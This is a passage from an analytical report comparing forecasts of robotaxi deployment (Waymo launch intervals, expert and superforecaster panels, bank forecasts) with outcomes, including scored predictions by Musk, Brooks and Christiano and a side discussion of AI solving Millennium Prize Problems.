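| Phoenix | April 2017 | October 2020 | 42 months |
| San Francisco | August 2021 | June 2024 | 34 months |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| Dallas | February 24, 2026 | August 4, 2026 | 5 months |
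| San Antonio | February 24, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | nearly 8 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 6 weeks |

Most of the dates for 2026 come from Waymo's announcements in *From the road* (2026), including the October 14 post on San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. The first two intervals, for Phoenix and San Francisco, are not quite comparable with the others because those cities began with safety drivers. Still, the wait was shorter in San Diego and Tampa than in Dallas or Los Angeles, where the first invited riders already rode in driverless cars.

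Waymo has also started launching in several cities at a time. It took nearly three years to expand its paid driverless service from its first city to its second. Its first same-day launch in several cities came in February 2026, when it opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed in September, and Las Vegas two weeks later.

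These intervals measure only the last stage of a launch, and Waymo controls its length by choosing when and how fast to invite riders. In Dallas, it had already carried nearly 150,000 people before it opened the service to everyone. Preparation time is a better test. Waymo said in November 2025 that it was starting to drive its cars manually in Tampa, and it took its first public riders there about ten months later. Orlando's mayor spoke of working with the company for "several months". Both suggest that BCG's two years is now too long for an experienced operator in a state with few permit requirements.

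A fleet partner and quick approval also saved some of that time. In Dallas, the car rental company Avis manages the fleet and its maintenance, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*, so Waymo does not have to build that operation itself. Permission can also come quickly outside California. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* reports that Nevada's regulator announced its approval in August, and Waymo opened there on September 14. By contrast, Musk said that approval in Europe, even for supervised driving, had taken "an immense amount of time", although the software needed little redesign.

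New services also start small. The Las Vegas service began with about 24 square miles, and the Dallas service opened to everyone before Waymo had tested without a driver on the city's freeways. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect an operator to need at least three years to cover a third of its target area in a typical US city, and that target is about a fifth of the urban area. A service that opened in 2026 would then cover roughly 7% of the urban area by 2029 or 2030.

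Waymo has already beaten that pace easily in Austin. It opened there in March 2025 and by the following January served 140 square miles, more than a fifth of the roughly 620-square-mile urban area. BCG's estimate looks much too pessimistic about territory, at least in a city where permits are easy to get. It may not be too pessimistic about rides, because spreading a few hundred cars over a larger area means longer waits and more empty driving.

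A robotaxi service also needs willing passengers. In a BCG survey of more than 9,000 people, 30% to 35% of American and European consumers were open to using a robotaxi, compared with about 60% in China. BCG expects the American figure to reach about 60% by around 2030, but warns that one serious crash could delay expansion for years.

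## What expert surveys and forecasting panels say

Permits, fleets, software and public trust all affect when robotaxis will become common, and no formula combines them. In surveys, people who follow the field weigh these factors themselves and estimate a year or a percentage.

### McKinsey's three surveys

McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry every two years since 2021. McKinsey's *What’s next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the views of 75 executives from that first round, McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* covers 2023, and 91 people answered in 2025. Their dates kept getting later:

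| Milestone | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
| Fully driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2028 to 2031 | 2032 |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | – | 2030 | 2032 |

In 2021 most respondents also expected private cars to have Level 4 highway driving by 2024 or 2025, but Tesla's customers still have to watch the road in late 2026.

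McKinsey's articles give two different robotaxi dates for the 2023 survey. The one published at the time gives 2030, while the one on the 2025 survey says the earlier answer was 2029. The difference may only be rounding, but it affects whether the forecast is still slipping. If the answer was 2030 both times, the date has stopped moving. If it moved from 2029 to 2030 in two years and keeps slipping at that rate, robotaxis will reach large scale in 2035.

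In 2021, McKinsey's respondents expected large-scale robotaxis to be at least five years away, and in 2025 they still expected them to be five years away. Their estimate for trucks went from at least five years to seven. On this record, they have been too optimistic, and anyone who thinks their 2030 date is too pessimistic has to explain why they would now err in the opposite direction.

One possible explanation is that the respondents changed what they meant by "large scale", which McKinsey does not define. Waymo now has about 4,500 cars and gives more than half a million rides a week. An executive in 2021 might well have called that large scale, in which case a forecast of "2026 or later" would have been right. By 2025, when robotaxis were already familiar in several cities, respondents may have taken the term to mean something much bigger.

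In 2021 and 2023, about 60% of respondents named regulation as the biggest bottleneck, but in 2025 they ranked high costs first. McKinsey also reports that the share expecting mass-market private cars to move to Level 3 or higher fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in 2025. The largest group, 49%, now expects most private cars in 2035 to have advanced driver assistance that a person must supervise.

### Forecasts of the ride-hailing share

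Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" what percentage of US ride-hailing trips will be provided by vehicles at Level 4 or above in 2027 and in 2030. The panel has 339 experts, about 40% of them in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. All three groups answered in the summer of 2025.

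| Group | Median for 2027 | Median for 2030 | Middle half of the 2030 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% | 3% to 25% |
| Public | 5% | 12% | 5% to 29% |

The experts were also unsure of their own answers. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance of less than 8% in 2030 and a one-in-four chance of more than 35%. When Murphy and colleagues combined everyone's uncertainty into one distribution, its middle half ran from 7% to 46%, so neither 10% nor 40% would be surprising.

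The panel gave its respondents a starting figure of 0.27% for late 2024, but the calculation uses Waymo's rate from April 2025. It divides 36,000 rides a day by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, or about 95 million a week. Dividing Waymo's late-2024 rides by 0.27% wrongly gives a market of 56 million trips a week, because the percentage wasn't calculated from those rides. However, California's records do suggest a smaller market, of about 52 million. If 95 million is right, a 20% share would be 19 million rides a week. To reach that by the end of 2030, Waymo would have to double its rides about every 11 months, rather than every 13 months for the smaller market.

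The wording is also slightly ambiguous, because the question is about trips "in" 2030, while Murphy and colleagues describe the answers as forecasts for the end of that year. If the share doubles annually, an average of 20% over 2030 means nearly 28% by the end of the year.

The experts' 2027 forecast of 7% already looks much too optimistic. If Waymo now provides 600,000 rides a week, it has between 0.6% and 1.2% of the market, depending on the market's size. At its recent average pace of one doubling a year, it would provide about 900,000 a week in 2027, or 1% to 2% of the market. That is close to the superforecasters' median and far below the experts' forecast. Tesla would have to add millions of weekly rides within a year for the experts to be right.

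An early miss matters for 2030 because the experts expected growth to slow after 2027. Their forecast rises from 7% in 2027 to 20% in 2030, which means doubling about every two years. If the share is 2% in 2027 and then grows at that pace, it will be only about 6% in 2030. To reach 20%, it would have to grow as fast after 2027 as the experts expected it to grow before then.

The written explanations show where some of the optimism came from. One expert assumed that Waymo's fleet would keep growing 2.3-fold a year, as planned, and reach 8,200 cars at the end of 2027 and 104,000 at the end of 2030, enough for 1.4% and 18% of trips. The expert then raised the forecast because Tesla might deploy five times as many cars as Waymo. Waymo has so far bought cars faster than this expert assumed, but each car gives about 19 rides a day instead of the assumed 24, and Tesla's driverless fleet is still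 small.

Experts who gave low forecasts cited snow, opposition from drivers, and the industry's history of broken promises. One thought Waymo's technology needed so much work in each region, "down to individual intersections", that growth would be linear. Waymo opened in several cities at a time in 2026, which is evidence against linear growth. One of those cities was Denver, where it will have to deal with snow.

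### How one superforecaster got to 17.3%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helped write the panel's report, explains his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He first checked the question's wording, including what counts as ride-hailing and whether SAE might change its definition of Level 4 before 2030. He then checked that the 0.27% figure measured the same thing as the final answer would, and wondered whether Tesla and others would publish their ride data as openly as Waymo.

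Next he looked at how other technologies had spread. He decided that robotaxis were probably just entering the steep part of an S-curve, and took one doubling a year as his trend, based on Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs. The rest is arithmetic:

0.27% × 2<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2.2% in 2027

0.27% × 2<sup>6</sup> ≈ 17.3% in 2030

Finally, he imagined that his forecast had been wrong and asked why. It might have been too low if regulators were relaxed and Elon Musk turned existing Teslas into robotaxis all at once, or too high if an accident led to a backlash. A single year without growth would cut 17.3% to 8.6%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median.

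The mismatched dates affect this forecast too. Mayland counted three doublings by 2027 and six by 2030, as though the 0.27% were from the end of 2024. Starting the count in April 2025 gives 1.7% at the end of 2027 and about 14% at the end of 2030. The correction is modest, and his 2027 forecast still looks much better than the experts'. He thinks they relied too much on the speed of AI progress. He compares that progress to charging a battery, and deployment to the battery's slow discharge, one city and one regulation at a time.

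### Bank and institute forecasts

Goldman Sachs's forecast that robotaxis will have 8% of the US market in 2030 assumes the fleet grows from more than 1,500 cars in 2025 to 35,000. This implies growth of about 90% a year, which would have produced roughly 3,500 cars by now. Waymo alone has more than that, so the forecast was too pessimistic about the first year or so. But Waymo's fleet has grown more slowly since June and could fall behind the growth the forecast implies.

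In an earlier forecast, Goldman Sachs expected a few million commercial robotaxis worldwide by 2030. If the United States, one of the two leading markets, has only 35,000 by then, nearly all the rest would have to be in China or in countries that have barely started. The same forecast put Level 4 cars at about 2.5% of new sales in 2030, down from a previous estimate of 3.5%.

BCG and the World Economic Forum give forecasts for 2035 rather than 2030. They expect driverless trucks to make up as much as 30% of new US truck sales that year. Their forecast for Level 4 in new personal cars is 4%, and they tested how far single events could move it. A technical breakthrough, their most favorable case, would raise it to 7.5%, and strict regulation after serious accidents would cut it to 0.5%. They changed one factor at a time, so a breakthrough that also made the systems cheaper and won over the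 public could have a larger effect.

### The same panel on mathematics

The panel made the opposite mistake about mathematics. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000, and only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters gave almost the same probability for 2030.

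AI solved two of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, between September and November 2026, more than four years before the 2030 deadline.

Other forecasters were no more accurate. In late 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that the next Millennium problem would be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. The Riemann forecast, which came from only 21 people, was 33 years too late. On a play-money betting site, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% before the proofs. In a much smaller market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the probability of no proof was 75%.

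Little in recent progress suggested that Alpöge's proof was coming. Before it, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had made a significant advance on prime numbers but that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

The prize's strict rules make the panel's forecast harder to score than it looks. According to Mayland, the Clay institute recognizes a solution only if a suitable outlet published it at least two years ago and mathematicians generally accept it. The panel's question also depends on the institute reporting that someone has found a solution. A proof published in a journal in early 2027 could not meet the two-year rule until 2029. The institute took more than seven years to recognize the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem solved earlier.

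Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule, and he will probably score well, even though AI solved the problems a year before the deadline. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that the company might solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. A different company produced the first solution 20 months after he said this.

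The rule may explain part of the panel's 20%. A forecaster who saw a 40% chance of a solution in time, and a 50% chance that the institute would recognize it by 2030, should have answered 20%. But the rule matters much less for 2040, and the median expert still saw a 40% chance of no recognized solution by then. Most of that 40% must have come from doubt about AI's ability. Some mathematicians on the panel wrote that current AI could recombine known techniques but lacked the creativity for such problems.

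### Software and services

Forecasters who adjust every AI forecast in the same direction would have been wrong on one of these two questions. Someone who concluded from self-driving cars that AI always takes longer than promised would have expected no famous proofs in 2026. Robotaxis' share of rides is well behind the experts' forecast for 2027, but a forecaster who took the proofs as evidence that experts underestimate AI might now expect it to beat the panel's 20%.

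A proof has to succeed only once, whereas a ride service has to work on every trip and expand city by city. Better AI can help with the driving, but companies still have to build depots. However, two questions are a small sample, and the answer to a yes-or-no question about a single proof depends much more on luck than the answer to a question about millions of rides.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) supports the distinction. In April and May 2026, its panel forecast the length of the software tasks, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. The superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts about cars, expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks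 by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

The experts' dates for human-level ability in general are far later. The panel defined AGI as a system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical job better than a strong professional, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, the same year as in Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by then moves the median to the later 2050s. The panel gave these answers before the proofs of September and November, and its record on mathematics is a reason to suspect that its AGI dates are too late.

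### Who answers, and what they know

McKinsey's respondents work in the industry, so they know the engineering and the costs, but many also need investors to believe in the industry. In 2021, people at start-ups gave earlier dates than people at established companies. Murphy and colleagues' panel has less at stake in robotaxis but less direct knowledge, since most of its members study AI or policy in general. The panel's professional groups differed about as often as expected by chance. Among the public, people with better forecasting records tended to predict slightly fewer driverless trips, which is weak evidence for the lower forecasts.

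Large panels also contain less independent information than their size suggests. Everyone on this panel saw the same 0.27% figure, and many cited the same Waymo announcements. Mayland's trend came partly from Goldman Sachs, so his forecast and the bank's are not independent evidence. The superforecasters and experts agreed closely on mathematics, and both groups were too cautious, so agreement alone is a poor reason for confidence.

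Questions that combine several milestones are especially hard to interpret. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would pick each as the best match that year. On average, the experts answered 28% for slow progress, leaving 72% for the two scenarios that include Level 5 robotaxis able to go anywhere a human driver can. The 72% is not their estimate of the chance of Level 5, because the scenarios also covered novels, science and household robots, and a panelist could choose one while rejecting its claim about cars.

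An expected share of votes is also not the same as a probability. If everyone were sure that 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario, they could also be sure that it would not win. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the blogger titotal made this argument against how it presented the answers.

AI may soon make such forecasts cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters, including FutureSearch's, now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year ago, they did worse on conditional questions, such as how Waymo's growth would change if California kept its freeway ban. They also depend on what companies publish. FutureSearch can only estimate Waymo's current ride count, and any 2030 forecast has to start from that estimate.

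## How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to check the expert panels' 2030 forecasts, but individuals have been predicting dates for driverless cars for more than a decade, and many of those dates have passed. Elon Musk is the best-known optimist, but the think tank RethinkX was bolder about how widely the cars would be used. In 2017 it forecast that by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval, on-demand fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95% of US passenger miles.

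The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that computers would drive soon. Their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor* used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complex to reduce to rules. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project and then co-founded Aurora, said in 2019 that self-driving cars would come into use gradually over 30 to 50 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every New Year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

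Others made bets. Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, describes losing about a dozen. The programmer Jeff Atwood, who blogs as codinghorror, announced a $10,000 charity bet against fellow programmer John Carmack in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. Carmack wins if Level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030.

In the table, "too early" means that the event came after the forecast date, or still has not come.

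| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What happened by December 5, 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane | 2004 | Driving in traffic is very hard to automate | Google revealed test cars that did it in 2010; public driverless rides began in 2020 | No date to score |
| Musk | October 2014 | Passengers can sleep through a trip by 2023 | Tesla's first rides without a monitor came in January 2026, in Austin | 2 to 3 years too early |
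| Christiano | Early 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing in 10 US cities by July 2023 | Waymo reached ten cities in 2026 | About 3 years too early |
| RethinkX | 2017 | 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 | About 0.01% of miles | Open, but almost certainly too early |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city, not before 2021 | Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, San Francisco in 2022 | Right, or 3 months too late |
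| Brooks | January 2018 | Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, not before 2025 | 2026 | Right |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in part of a major US city, not before 2032 | Open to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | 7.5 years too late, but Brooks disputes this |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, not before 2028 | Waymo serves 15 | Open |
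| Musk | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020, more than 1,000 now | At least 6 years too early |
| Urmson | 2019 | Driverless cars spread over 30 to 50 years | Robotaxis in some cities | Open until at least 2049 |
| Carmack | 2022 | Level 5 cars in major cities by January 1, 2030 | No Level 5 car | Open |
| Musk | July 2025 | Tesla ride-hailing without drivers for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Paying riders still had a Tesla employee aboard that December | At least 1 year too early |
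| Brooks | January 2026 | Tesla's car without a steering wheel is years from realistic deployment | Public rides began in September 2026 | At least a year too late |
| Musk | December 2026 | Driverless Teslas work everywhere on Earth in 2027 | – | Open |

The RethinkX forecast has four years left. Waymo's cars drive 6 million miles a week, or about 312 million a year, while all US driving totals 3.2 trillion miles a year. For driverless cars to reach 95% of that total by the end of 2030, their mileage would have to double every 3.7 months. Missing that date would not necessarily prove the forecast wrong, because its ten years start at regulatory approval, which American states have granted at different times or not at all.

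### Musk's deadlines

Musk usually expected full autonomy within one to three years. In December 2015 he said it was about two years away, in June 2016 less than two, and in November 2018 he expected it the following year. In February 2019 he said he was certain that by the end of the year a Tesla could find its owner in a parking lot and drive the whole trip without an intervention. He made the forecast of a million robotaxis two months later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), Brooks recalls agreeing with the investor Kai-Fu Lee that they would eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020, when there were none.

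His longest forecast was one of his best. In 2014 he expected that by 2023 people could fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination, and in a few places they now can. An error of two or three years on a nine-year forecast is proportionally far smaller than an error of six years or more on a one-year forecast.

Musk's recent forecasts of how widely driverless Teslas would operate have also failed. In January 2026 he expected them in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year, and in May he expected them nationwide by then, according to CBT News' *Elon Musk predicts self-driving domination within a decade* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026) reports that Tesla had driverless service in eight cities on December 3. Roughly a tenth of Americans live in those metropolitan areas, and Tesla covers only parts of them. Musk did better when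 he promised things only a few weeks or months ahead. A Tesla drove itself from the factory to its buyer by the day he had named in June 2025, and Cybercab production began in April 2026 as he had said, though very slowly.

At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). MarketBeat adds that he acknowledged government approvals could limit where people can use it. This makes the forecast hard to score, because if the software is ready but few governments allow it, Musk can say it works even though nobody will have tested that claim in most countries. Ehsan notes that minutes later Musk was much more careful about selling Cybercabs, which run only inside mapped boundaries.

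The forecast at least gives a probability, so the outcome can count for or against the forecaster. If the event doesn't happen, the odds on who is the better forecaster would shift by a factor of 90 toward a rival who gave it a 10% chance. Success would also be remarkable, because a car that drives itself everywhere is close to Level 5 and would probably win Carmack's bet two years early.

### Brooks's scorecard

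Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it is correct even if the event never happens. For example, he predicted no dedicated freeway lane for driverless cars before 2021, and nobody has built one, but this is little evidence of how well he judges dates. He thinks he was slightly too optimistic overall. He expected electric cars to reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, which people on Twitter called pessimistic, but their share was under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025.

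By ordinary standards, Brooks's worst miss is his 2032 date for a taxi service without fixed stops. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he does not count the prediction as failed, because the cars still rely on people. He says that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that went wherever its passenger told it to with no further human control, and that a remote person giving the car advice is "not what level 4 promises".

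SAE International's standard allows remote assistance at Level 4, and by that definition Brooks's date was 7.5 years too late. In a Hacker News thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, posted by calvinfo, one commenter accuses him of "rules lawyering" and notes that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. But disengagement counts exclude the requests for advice that worry Brooks. He reports a belief that those come every few miles, but Waymo's California cars stopped for help about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026.

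Brooks has a better argument about cost. A robotaxi company has to pay people to do things that a taxi driver would do, such as closing doors, dealing with blocked streets and noticing problems with the car. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Remote staff can also become overloaded. During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for a reply blocked junctions.

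Brooks also saw the problem outside his house, on a steep San Francisco street. An empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off its lift, and he had to walk toward the car to make it back up. He infers that someone working remotely eventually turned it around. A human driver would have seen that the truck wasn't about to move and taken another route.

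Brooks has not applied his definition consistently. In 2021 he refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, because it had remote overseers. Yet in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) he described his three rides with Cruise in San Francisco as "truly driverless". He withdrew the description a year later, after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. One of his dates is also uncertain. The 2021 scorecard gives 2022 for the first driverless taxi service, while the 2026 scorecard gives 2021. If 2022 is right, and the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city, the prediction was 15 months too late.

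Brooks's more recent pessimism is easier to check. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service, that the Cybercab, its planned car without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment", and that he would not be surprised if it never came. Public rides in the Cybercab began in Austin eight months later, and by December Freedom Bunker put the number in Texas at more than 1,000. Brooks also expected Waymo to end 2026 with about ten cities, and it had 15 by September. Waymo still seems unlikely to beat his date for 50 of the 100 biggest cities, because it would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027.

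### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He then made the same or similar bets about a dozen times, because everyone he talked to disagreed. He put the probability at 60%, so he expected to gain only 20 cents for each dollar staked. He bet more to make his position clear than to make money. His estimate was 50% to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018.

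Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. Almost everyone he asked in technology and universities thought 50% was too high, and the three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He thought they were too confident that the problems of 2016 would still be problems seven years later.

When the deadline came, he thought only Phoenix might meet the terms. One reader objected that Cruise was running in several cities. Others replied that it had waiting lists and that many San Francisco customers could use it only in half the city, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

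The terms of Christiano's forecast have since been met, though the date again depends on whether cities with waiting lists count. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced on February 24 that the company had reached ten metropolitan areas, and Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) reported the same total, but riders in the four newest areas needed an invitation. Waymo opened to everyone in Miami and Orlando on April 15, in Houston on August 20, in Dallas the same month, and in three more cities in October. In July the company already claimed "over 10 cities" where anyone could hail a car, although three of its Texas services were still by invitation. The tenth city opened to everyone between August and October, depending on whether Nashville counts and whether San José is separate from San Francisco. Christiano's date was therefore about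 three years too early, or two years and seven months if invitation-only service counts.

Some of the bets set a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. The bettors would calculate coverage by multiplying the share of days when the weather allowed driving by the share of commutes that started and ended inside the service area. This condition is almost certainly still unmet. In Nashville, for instance, Waymo covers 50 square miles, about a tenth of the city.

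In July 2023 a reader asked Christiano whether he would take the same bet again for July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median of 2.5 years for 10 of the 50 largest US cities and 3.5 years for the version with commutes. To show how unsure he was, he said he had typed lower numbers and changed them within a minute. The first forecast pointed to January 2026, which was seven to nine months too early. The second points to January 2027.

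Christiano now thinks he should have said 30% to 40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The result is only weak evidence for a lower forecast, since it shifts the odds toward 10% over 60% by a factor of 2.25. The dozen bets he lost don't make the evidence stronger, because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

Christiano concluded that the gap between a pretty good system and one that is good enough was much larger than he had guessed from outside, and that experts knew about obstacles they could not easily explain. One commenter added that during deployment, engineers solve what everybody thought was the main obstacle, then find many smaller ones behind it. Christiano now gives more weight to sceptics, but not a lot more, because his predictions about AI had missed about equally often in both directions. He also doubts that driving is a good guide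 to other work, because a driver has to make a long series of quick decisions without a chance to check them, while a programmer can write tests.

He gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically important as cheap simulations of any human expert would be. The AI researchers he most respected thought this was too low, whereas the people in the self-driving car field had thought 30% by 2023 was too high for their technology.

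### Whether the errors show a bias

Companies' public forecasts have been too early. Brooks keeps a list of executives' predictions that he copied from a website in March 2017. By January 2021, 12 of the 21 had passed their dates without coming true. His 2026 scorecard counts 20 predictions, and all 18 that had come due had failed. An early date helps a company raise money and sell cars, and Ehsan notes that autonomy supports much of Tesla's market value of $1.68 trillion. In 2024 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's timelines after the company's lawyers successfully argued that his statements were "corporate puffery". Such dates are not reliable evidence of anyone's median forecast.

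Some people inside the industry were less hopeful in private. The three engineers Christiano consulted in 2016 were more pessimistic than he was, and they were right about his deadline. Three people are a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that the companies' public dates were a poor guide to what their engineers believed. McKinsey's respondents answered anonymously and so had less reason to sound optimistic, but the dates they gave also kept moving later, so incentives can't explain all of the optimism.

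Forecasters with nothing to sell have missed in both directions. Christiano and RethinkX predicted dates that were too early, while Brooks's dates for San Francisco and the Cybercab were too late. In June 2025 bettors gave Tesla less than a one-in-three chance of opening its Austin service to all residents in July, according to Fortune (2025). They were right to doubt that it would, since Tesla was still vetting its riders at the end of the year. Fourteen forecasts picked for a table cannot properly measure bias. That would require many questions fixed in advance, as in the tournament on vehicle innovations that Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018) describe in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*.

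Sceptics were most clearly wrong about what a car could do, while the optimists' largest errors were about how many people would soon use it. Levy and Murnane looked wrong six years after their book, when Google revealed that its cars were driving in traffic, but the public could not hail a driverless car for another ten years. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, so engineers let the software learn from examples instead. Brooks warns against assuming that research, hype and deployment move at the same speed. Forecasts of technical progress can also be too early. Musk expected a Tesla to drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls, but the drive did not happen by then.

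Famous failed forecasts make people seem more optimistic than they were, because a chief executive who promises driverless cars next year gets more press than one who expects them in 2045. Forecasts of early dates are also tested first. Suppose that in 2017 a hundred people forecast an event that will happen in 2030, and that half of them gave earlier dates and half gave later ones, so the group as a whole was unbiased. By 2026, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, but the forecasts of 2040 can't yet be shown to be wrong. People learn how many forecasts were too pessimistic only once the event occurs, as happened with San Francisco in 2024.

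For the same reason, Musk's long record of failed predictions cannot show that his next date is too early. Someone who predicts "next year" every year will be wrong many times before being right. His record is a good reason to ignore his confidence, but Tesla's mileage is separate evidence. Freedom Bunker reports that Tesla's total driverless miles rose from 2 million on September 30 to more than 10 million on December 3, an average of nearly 900,000 a week. That is about nine times Tesla's pace in August, but only about 15% of Waymo's pace.

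A forecaster could correct for past optimism by lengthening the predicted wait instead of rejecting the date. Christiano's ten-city milestone took about 1.4 times as long as he allowed in 2016, and about 1.25 times as long as he allowed in 2023. Lengthening the wait by the same factors would move a mid-2025 forecast for the end of 2030 to between mid-2032 and early 2033. This adjustment is based on one person's forecasts of one milestone. It may also correct for the same error twice, because some of the experts who forecast robotaxis' share of rides had already lowered their numbers to account for the industry's broken promises.
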